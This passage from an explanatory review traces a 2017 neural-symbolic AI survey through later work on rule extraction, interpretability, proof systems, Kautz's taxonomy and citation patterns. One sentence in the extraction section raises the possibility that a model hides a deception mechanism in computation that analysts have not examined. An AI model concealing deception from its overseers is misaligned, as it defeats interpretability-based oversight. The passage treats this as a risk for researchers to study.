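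Each of these rules is readable on its own, but there are very many. The researchers sampled 100 features from each of the model's 144 attention heads. At 100 rules per feature, that would be more than a million rules for a sample of the features in a very small model.

In *Neuron-Anchored Rule Extraction for Large Language Models via Contrastive Hierarchical Ablation*, Sovrano, Dominici and Langheinrich (2026) worked with models of up to 7 billion parameters. For arithmetic, a language model first generates simple properties of the problems, such as "the first number is divisible by 3" or "the result is between 175 and 200". The method builds if-then rules from these properties to separate the problems the model gets right from those it gets wrong. It then replaces the activity of groups of neurons with a baseline value, and narrows the groups down to single neurons whose replacement changes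 the answers. Finally, for each of these neurons, it learns a rule that predicts which answers will change.

Across six combinations of model and task, the method found 1,749 such neurons, and 399 of them (23%) received a rule that predicted well on new cases. Neutralising all the neurons it had found for arithmetic turned at least 97.6% of the correct answers wrong, so the method does find neurons that matter. But even the good rules only predict when a neuron matters and don't explain how the model calculates. Earlier work that Sovrano and colleagues cite suggests there may be no single procedure to extract, because language models seem to do arithmetic with many rough heuristics whose effects add up.

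Another option is to train networks to be easier to read. *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025) describes language models trained with most of their weights forced to zero. Their circuits for particular tasks are about 16 times smaller than those of ordinary models that predict text equally well. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) reports that a substantial fraction of the remaining weights can be explained individually, far more than in dense models. The models people use today are not sparse in this way.

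Researchers now study networks far larger than the survey's "thousands of neurones", but they explain only a fraction of what these networks do. Barez and colleagues note that one current tool can need thousands of hours of processor time for a model with 9 billion parameters, and they consider it intractable for the largest models. Explanations can also turn out to be wrong or incomplete. In 2023, one group explained how small networks learn certain algebraic operations. A second group found that explanation incomplete in 2024, and a third found in 2025 that both groups' explanations were incomplete.

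Extraction is also where Besold and colleagues come closest to discussing safety. They want extraction so that a system can explain its output and experts can validate what it has learned. Their only other mention of safety is an aside, in a passage on human-level AI, about avoiding "less desirable technological or social scenarios", which they call "highly speculative". They don't discuss what a partial extraction might miss, which Barez and colleagues treat as a central risk. If analysts examine 30% of a model's computation and find no mechanism for deception, the other 70% may still contain one.

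### Agents that learn, reason and act

Besold and colleagues sketch a layered agent. Its lowest layer processes sensor data. The next layer links symbols to the objects the agent perceives and repairs these links when they fail. A third layer, with networks like NSCA's, builds increasingly abstract descriptions, and a top layer reasons by analogy and revises the agent's concepts. The results then guide the lower layers. The hard part is making information flow in both directions, since the agent has to derive general knowledge from raw sensor data and also use that knowledge to change how it interprets the data.

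Work in robotics provides some evidence that combining neural and symbolic methods helps. Jiayuan Mao, whose work is described in Scientific American's *Could Symbolic AI Unlock Human-Like Intelligence?* (2025), used a neural network to recognise objects and a symbolic algorithm to answer questions about how they are arranged. Mao says that a purely neural system would need 700,000 training examples to reach 99% accuracy on this task, while the combined system needs a tenth as many and reaches 92% with a hundredth of the examples. A similar system did much better than a neural one at guiding a robot that met unfamiliar objects while washing dishes or making tea.

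In *Even more good news for the future of neurosymbolic AI*, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus describes a hybrid system by Duggan, Lorang, Lu and Scheutz that used nearly two orders of magnitude less energy than its neural competitor. He adds that its designers built it for one purpose, and that a general system would have to determine on its own what each task requires.

Software agents are much more general. Coding agents such as Anthropic's Claude Code read files, write programs, run them and correct their own mistakes, so they reason and act in a cycle. They match the survey's design less well in how they learn, because in that design experience would change the agent's lasting knowledge. The results of a test run influence what a coding agent does next, but the language model's weights normally stay the same while it works.

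### Automating science, starting with proofs

In 2015, d'Avila Garcez, Besold and colleagues had already named two obstacles to resolving the tenth issue. Nobody knew how to implement analogy between different subjects in a network, or how a network could discover such analogies without symbols.

Progress has been fastest in mathematics, where a program can check the result. A proof checker such as Lean accepts a proof, written in a formal language, only if every step follows by fixed rules. A neural network can therefore propose many steps, most of them useless, and the checker will still reject any false proof. Google DeepMind's AlphaProof works this way. In 2026 its AlphaProof Nexus system, which combines language models with a theorem prover, proved several open problems posed by Paul Erdős. AlphaGeometry, an earlier DeepMind system, also uses symbolic methods in training. Its network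 learned the rules from artificial problems generated by a symbolic program, whereas the survey's cycle translates rules directly into weights.

This automates a large part of mathematical research, but the survey's aim was wider. Lean can confirm that a theorem follows from its assumptions, but not that the formal statement captures the question a mathematician meant to ask. Nor can it confirm that a hypothesis about a disease is true, which takes experiments. The proof systems also provide little evidence about reasoning by analogy, since they can succeed by search without transferring ideas between subjects.

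### Equal in principle, different in practice

The survey takes its equivalence results from three sources. Siegelmann (1999) covers what physically buildable machines can compute. Van Rooij (2008) covers tractability: neural and symbolic systems differ by at most a polynomial overhead, so a problem that is tractable for one is tractable for the other. Leitgeb (2005) compares networks that spread each piece of knowledge over many units with symbolic systems whose conclusions can change when new facts arrive, as in the penguin example. He found no substantial difference in what the two can represent or solve.

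Leitgeb's proof shows only that a counterpart exists. It gives no procedure for deriving the matching rules from a network's weights. Listing every joint state of a network of on-off units is impractical, because 300 units have about 10^90 joint states, more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. Polynomial overhead can also make a translation impractical. If a translation squares the number of steps, a million-step calculation takes a trillion steps.

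The results also leave out learning. Two systems may be able to compute the same function, but one may need ten times as many examples to learn it, as in Mao's comparison. Besold and colleagues therefore wanted a finer theory that would account for the polynomial overhead itself and for resources the usual analysis ignores, such as the number of spikes in a brain-like network or the number of samples a random network needs before it settles. On the symbolic side, they wanted to know which features of a problem make it hard.

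There is little sign of such a general theory in 2026. The closest thing may be the mathematics of reasoning shortcuts, which gives conditions under which a network trained only on final answers will learn the intended concepts. This explains why a symbol may take on a different meaning in a trained network, while in a logic program it keeps the meaning its author gave it.

### The other six issues

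Learning from unlabelled data is now standard, since language models train mostly on unlabelled text. Incremental learning is less settled, and Marconato and colleagues warn that systems that have learned concepts wrongly may behave erratically when they take on new tasks one after another. Parallel processors made large neural networks practical, but there are few measurements of how much parallelism helps neural-symbolic systems, and Scientific American suggests that these systems may need new hardware to run efficiently.

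A system that learns how to organise its own components is still mostly a goal. Brandon Colelough, a computer scientist quoted by Scientific American, wants AI "conductors" that would coordinate neural and symbolic parts, and thinks AlphaGeometry does this well but only in a limited context. There is new theory on fibring, but it has had little practical use. Little work seems to have been done on a proof theory or type theory for neural networks.

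The central mechanism called "attention" in language models weights earlier words and does not model human attention. The survey's interest in emotions came from psychology. Fear and disgust are both unpleasant, but fear is much more likely to trigger flight, so a single utility score would lose the difference. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* (2026) lists an Anthropic paper from the same year on emotion concepts in a language model. Little research appears to have addressed the contrast between emotions and utility functions.

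### What the survey expected and what came instead

Besold and colleagues wrote that the symbolic knowledge and complex data structures needed for human-level AI were "way outside the scope" of the neural methods of the time. There was still evidence for this some years later. In 2023 Marcus and Doug Lenat reported an experiment in which GPT-3 translated an English question into the formal language of Cyc, a large database of common-sense facts. According to Scientific American, the translation looked right at first but contained serious errors, including one that had a date touching a blue object. Current language models write long working programs and formal proofs, so the judgement no longer holds.

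The survey described neural systems that already did symbolic tasks. One image-captioning system encoded a picture with one network and turned the code into a sentence with another, using no database of background knowledge. Neural Turing Machines gave a network a separate memory. Because the network could read from and write to many memory locations at once, to different degrees, ordinary training methods could adjust the whole system. The system learned simple algorithms from examples and applied them to cases beyond its training. Other networks completed visual analogies, answered questions using a stored memory, or invented signals that let a team of agents solve logic riddles.

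Besold and colleagues regarded the captioning systems as proof that purely connectionist designs could handle such tasks. They called AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program, closer to genuinely neural-symbolic. It used one network to suggest promising moves and another to judge positions, while a tree search explored possible continuations. The networks made the search feasible by reducing the number of moves to consider.

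Besold and colleagues suggested that a leading application might combine neural networks for images with existing symbolic systems for text. At the time, many text systems relied on large hand-built resources such as WordNet, a database of word meanings. They argued that even a neural network that performed as well as these systems would be very hard to maintain and validate. Neural networks have since taken over text as well, and one model can now handle both text and images. Symbolic systems now often receive their input from language models. *Neuro-Symbolic Frameworks* (2025) describes systems in which a language model writes the rules, or translates a question into logic for a separate program to solve. The concern about validation has held up better, because researchers can still explain little of how a large model works.

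Researchers still work with existing symbolic resources. *(Actual) Neurosymbolic AI*, by Hitzler, Shimizu and colleagues, reports on a 2025 Dagstuhl seminar about combining deep learning with knowledge graphs, which store facts as links between things.

### Does current AI vindicate the programme?

Richard Sutton, a Turing Award winner, comes closest to the view that larger neural networks have made the programme unnecessary. In a 2019 essay, "The bitter lesson", he argued that methods that use more computing power for search and learning had repeatedly outperformed attempts to build human knowledge into AI. In 2025 he said that the lesson still applied and that adding a more hand-crafted symbolic element was "probably a mistake", according to Scientific American. According to the same article, Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks, has called neuro-symbolic approaches "incompatible" with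 how neural networks learn.

Marcus, in *The biggest advance in AI since the LLM*, takes the opposite view. Leaked source code for Claude Code contained a 3,167-line component with 486 branch points, which Marcus describes as classical symbolic AI. Marcus also counts AlphaProof, AlphaGeometry and tools that let a language model run code as neuro-symbolic, and sees their success as vindication. Most members of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence who answered a 2025 survey also thought neural networks alone would not reach human-level intelligence, but this was their opinion, and AI has advanced a great deal since. The roboticist Leslie Kaelbling considers the argument a distraction and uses whatever makes robots better.

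The leaked code is weak evidence for Marcus's claim that Claude Code is better because it is neuro-symbolic and not because of scaling, since almost all software contains if-then branches. Separating the two causes would require running the same program with a weaker language model, and the same language model without the program. Proof checkers make a better case, because the network can't guarantee by itself that a proof is correct. Sutton argues against hand-built knowledge but in favour of search, so his argument doesn't clearly count against proof checkers. AlphaGo also uses search, so it fits both Marcus's account and Sutton's.

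The disagreement is partly about what the programme was. Besold and colleagues mainly wanted networks that encode rules in their weights, reason through their own computation and allow people to extract the rules in readable form. A language model that calls a proof checker keeps the formal rules outside the network, which makes it a hybrid in Bader and Hitzler's sense. Besold and colleagues thought hybrids could prepare the way for fully integrated systems, and they suggested only a loose connection for their proposed image and text application. Such loose combinations now work very well, but integrated systems that let people insert and extract rules still exist only on a small scale.

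## How later authors cited the survey and what replaced its classification

Researchers still cite the survey in 2026, mostly as a general reference on the field. They classify individual systems with other schemes, the most influential of which is probably the taxonomy Henry Kautz presented in 2020.

### Why citation counts are unreliable

The dblp bibliography lists the 2017 preprint and the 2021 chapter separately. An index that treats them as two works splits the survey's citations between them.

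Faulty references split the chapter's citations further. *Auto-Formalizing Neuro-Symbolic Predictors* (Bortolotti, Chen and colleagues, 2026) omits six of the chapter's thirteen authors from its reference, including Besold. It lists de Penning's company, Illuminoo B.V., as an author and prints Gerson Zaverucha's name as "COPPE Gerson Zaverucha", adding the name of a research institute in Rio de Janeiro. Software probably caused the error by misreading the chapter's title page, which prints affiliations right after names. The preface to the *Compendium of Neurosymbolic Artificial Intelligence*, a 2023 collection of 30 papers, also omits Besold and lists d'Avila Garcez first. Because both references leave out the first author and date the chapter to 2022, an index that matches works by first author and year could miss them.

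Rankless' 2025 profile *Tarek R. Besold*, which uses data from the open index OpenAlex, lists 398 citations for all 29 of Besold's papers together. This total is an upper limit for the survey in this index. Rankless counts a citation only if the citing paper has itself been cited, so citations from new papers show up late.

### What citing authors use the survey for

Three works, from 2023, 2024 and 2026, certainly cite the survey. Two cite it as a general reference, and one cites it as an attempt to define the field. The sample is small, and one of the three came from a search for the garbled reference, so we can't tell from them how common each use is.

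Cunnington, Law and colleagues (2024), in *The Role of Foundation Models in Neuro-Symbolic Learning and Reasoning*, cite the survey when they mention the "various NeSy systems proposed in the literature". Their system learns both the rules of a task and the concepts those rules use. In one test, it sees pictures of playing cards and learns that the player with the highest card in the first player's suit wins the round. A model that handles both images and text first learns to name rank and suit from a few labelled cards. A symbolic learner then looks for the shortest set of rules that explains who won. With four players, there are about 6.5 million ways to assign cards to the pictures, which makes it hard to learn the cards and the rules at the same time. Cunnington and colleagues report that their system was more accurate than all the neural and neuro-symbolic systems they compared it with.

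Bortolotti and colleagues cite the survey twice, once for the field's promise and once for its range of approaches. Their paper addresses a problem that the survey's four-step cycle does not cover. The cycle begins with existing rules, but many users have no expert who could write them in logic. Bortolotti and colleagues therefore used language models to translate plain descriptions into formulas.

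One of their examples is the rule that a car moves forward if the light is green and the road is clear. Of the eight possible combinations, the rule excludes one: green, clear and not moving. If a neural network gives that combination a probability of 20%, their main type of predictor sets that probability to zero and divides the other seven by 0.8 so that they add up to 1. A formula that is too permissive lets wrong outputs through, but one that is too strict does more damage because it prevents the predictor from ever giving some of the correct answers. Formulas written by the best language models led to predictions about as good as those from hand-written formulas, while smaller models struggled.

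The editors of the *Compendium of Neurosymbolic Artificial Intelligence* list the survey with Bader and Hitzler's 2005 survey and a 2021 overview among works that "have sought to define the discipline", and add that these efforts are still scattered. They think the most important distinction is whether a system uses networks to do symbolic reasoning or symbols to do the work of a network, because this affects how to evaluate it. For example, accuracy is a sensible measure for a classifier but makes little sense for a formal proof.

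None of the three relies on a particular result from the survey, such as the equivalence of networks and symbolic systems or the capacity of fibred networks.

### How Lamb's later surveys changed the position

By the end of 2020, Lamb and d'Avila Garcez had written three more surveys together. *Neural-Symbolic Computing* (d'Avila Garcez, Gori and colleagues, 2019) refers to NSCA and the 2005 survey alongside newer systems such as DeepProbLog and Logic Tensor Networks.

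Lamb, d'Avila Garcez and colleagues (2020), in *Graph Neural Networks Meet Neural-Symbolic Computing*, turned to networks that work on graphs. Such a network stores a list of numbers for each node and repeatedly updates it using the lists of neighbouring nodes. It applies the same learned update to every node, so it can handle graphs of different sizes. Lamb had earlier helped train a network of this kind to decide whether a route through a set of cities could stay below a given length. Graphs suit relational problems because each object can have its own node, whereas the core method in its basic form had to encode a whole set of facts as one number.

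The most ambitious of the three is in d'Avila Garcez and Lamb's *Neurosymbolic AI* (2020). The preprint's hundred references include the 2005 survey and the short 2015 paper from the Dagstuhl seminar, but not the 2017 survey, which both men had co-written. On two points they return to d'Avila Garcez's stronger claims from 2010. They write that representation precedes learning, and extend the claim to reasoning. They also make modularity one of five basic ingredients of a neurosymbolic system, along with gradient-based training, a symbolic language, reasoning and constraint satisfaction.

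D'Avila Garcez and Lamb moved further from the 2017 position on where reasoning should take place. A designer can translate symbols into a network and have the network reason, or can build a hybrid by connecting the network to a separate symbolic system. Besold and colleagues had seen hybrids mainly as preparation for full integration. D'Avila Garcez and Lamb think the hybrid "may be the best option in practice", and note that they had begun to work on hybrids after two decades on integrated systems.

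One reason is efficiency. They write that early attempts at reasoning inside networks did not look promising in practice, citing SHRUTI and a 1995 paper by Pinkas, among others. They also give the example of unification, which matches two expressions by finding values for their variables. To match "X is a parent of Bob" with "Anne is a parent of Bob", a program sets X to Anne. Symbolic programs do this efficiently, but unification is notoriously difficult to implement in a neural network.

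Another argument concerns the quantifiers of first-order logic. In principle, a system can learn "every swan is white" only by seeing every swan, but it can learn "there is a black swan" from one example. The first statement is easier to reason with because it applies directly to any particular swan. The second doesn't identify the swan, so a reasoner has to introduce a name for an unknown individual. D'Avila Garcez and Lamb conclude that a learner must adopt general rules before seeing every case and be ready to withdraw them, which requires logics whose conclusions can change.

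"Neurosymbolic AI: The 3rd Wave" replaced the survey's eleven research issues with three challenges. The first is to extract first-order and more complex knowledge from very large networks in a way that is provably correct, efficient and covers the whole model. This is a stricter version of a challenge from 2017. The second is commonsense and combinatorial reasoning about what a large network has learned. The third is communication between people and networks, which has no close counterpart among the eleven issues. It would require an agent that can argue with its user, ask questions and check whether it has understood.

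### Kautz's six types

Kautz's taxonomy sorts systems by how they combine neural and symbolic parts. He presented it in a lecture at a large AI conference in New York in February 2020. The descriptions below follow d'Avila Garcez and Lamb's account, but the example rule, that a car must stop for a pedestrian or a red light, is added here.

1. An ordinary deep network has symbols only as its input and output, as in machine translation. It could read a description of the road and answer "stop". D'Avila Garcez and Lamb concede that some people find it a stretch to include this type.
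2. A symbolic problem-solver uses a network as a helper. A program could search through possible manoeuvres and use a network to judge which ones look promising.
3. A network and a symbolic system do different jobs and exchange results. The network recognises the pedestrian and the light, and a logic program derives "stop". DeepProbLog is an example.
4. Symbolic knowledge goes into the training data. A program could use the rule to label thousands of situations, and a network would then learn from the labels. Kautz's example is a network that Guillaume Lample and François Charton trained to do symbolic mathematics.
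5. A rule becomes a soft constraint on training. The network incurs a penalty whenever it answers "go" at a red light. Logic Tensor Networks work this way.
6. The network itself carries out genuine symbolic reasoning. It would combine the stopping rule with other rules and search through the possible consequences. As of 2020, d'Avila Garcez and Lamb knew of no full system that could do this for problems with many combinations.

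AlphaGo is Type 2, because its tree search runs outside the networks.

NSCA fits none of Kautz's original descriptions well, but d'Avila Garcez and Lamb expand Type 4 to include systems that translate rules into a network's initial weights. NSCA belongs there if its designers load it with rules before training. If it instead learns everything from recorded drives, the symbols appear only when someone extracts them, and the taxonomy has no obvious place for it.

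The core method also fits the wider version of Type 4 when someone builds the network directly from a logic program. Its learning experiments fit even Kautz's narrower version, because their training data came from a known program.

Pinkas's proof networks also have rules in their weights, but they search for a proof through their own activity, which brings them close to Type 6. D'Avila Garcez and Lamb accept this overlap and say that some Type 4 systems can reason internally, though with a separate unit for each concept. Markov logic has no neural network, so it falls outside the taxonomy.

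The 2017 scheme doesn't distinguish AlphaGo from NSCA, since both combine learning with symbolic methods and both can be described by their principles, mechanisms and applications. Kautz's types separate them because AlphaGo's symbolic part stays outside its networks, while NSCA's rules are in its weights. Besold and colleagues thought AlphaGo was close to genuinely neural-symbolic, but it is one of the looser combinations among Kautz's types. Kautz's numbering doesn't rank the types by quality, and he said the next step was to find out which technique works best.

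### Other classifications

In *Neuro-Symbolic Artificial Intelligence: Current Trends* (2021), Sarker, Zhou and colleagues sorted recent conference papers into Kautz's categories. Hitzler co-wrote both this paper and the 2017 survey, so at least three of the survey's authors were using Kautz's scheme within four years.

Yu, Yang and colleagues (2021), in *A Survey on Neural-symbolic Learning Systems*, sort systems by how their neural and symbolic parts help each other. In "learning for reasoning", a network speeds up a symbolic search or supplies the symbols for it. In "reasoning for learning", symbolic knowledge guides a network's training. In "learning-reasoning", each part's output feeds into the other. These categories don't line up with Kautz's types. D'Avila Garcez and Lamb put both DeepProbLog and Jiayuan Mao's system for answering questions about images in Type 3, but Yu and colleagues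 put Mao's system under "learning for reasoning" and DeepProbLog under "learning-reasoning".

Other authors stopped giving each system a single label. *A Boxology of Design Patterns for Hybrid Learning and Reasoning Systems* describes each system as an arrangement of standard building blocks, and its patterns covered every system in a test set of more than 50 papers. A chapter in the Compendium applied a similar approach to nearly 500 papers on systems that combine machine learning with Semantic Web technology, which gives online data a machine-readable meaning, and found 41 patterns in six groups. Marra, Dumančić and colleagues, in *From statistical relational to neurosymbolic artificial intelligence*, compare systems along seven dimensions, such as whether a system learns only the numbers attached to given rules or also the rules themselves. They also cover statistical relational AI, which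 combines logic with probability, so their scheme includes Markov logic. Bader and Hitzler's 2005 survey was already built around separate dimensions, which classify a system like NSCA better than a single list of types does.

Recent work rarely starts from the survey's 2017 classification. *Neuro-Symbolic Frameworks*, a 2025 comparison of programming tools for building neuro-symbolic systems, cites the volume that contains the survey. *Reasoning in Neurosymbolic AI* (2025) still refers to two of the survey's example systems, NSCA and Pinkas's symmetric networks. Bortolotti and colleagues sort predictors by the logic they support and by whether they enforce rules through probabilities or degrees of truth. They cite the survey just before introducing these distinctions but take neither from it.

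### Criticism

Nobody appears to have published a critique of the survey. Yu and colleagues come closest, describing two earlier surveys, one of which is probably the 2017 one, as comprehensive but "primarily theoretical", without a thorough introduction to specific techniques. This is only partly fair, because the 2017 survey explains several techniques at length. But it gives few experimental results and would be little help to a reader choosing between the methods.

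The survey's coverage is also uneven. At least one of its authors had worked on each of its four main examples: NSCA, the proof networks, the core method and Markov logic. Besold and colleagues were open about this, describing the survey in their abstract as the "personal ideas and views" of several researchers. That justifies leaving out other systems more than it justifies the lack of evidence about the ones they included.

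Some of the strongest criticism of the underlying work comes from researchers who co-wrote the survey. One example is d'Avila Garcez and Lamb's remark about efficiency. Another is a footnote in the article by Sarker, Zhou, Eberhart and Hitzler, who concede that the "Cantor space" approach did not scale. Hitzler had helped to develop this approach, which is the core method's way of coding sets of facts as real numbers.

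The survey's most obvious limitation is now its age. It discusses AlphaGo and Neural Turing Machines but predates DeepProbLog and large language models. In the 2021 book, Besold and colleagues left the period after 2017 to the other chapters. Readers of the whole book therefore get the later work, but authors often cite the chapter alone. Cunnington and colleagues cite it for the variety of existing systems, but the papers they give as examples all date from 2018 or later, so the chapter covers none of them.
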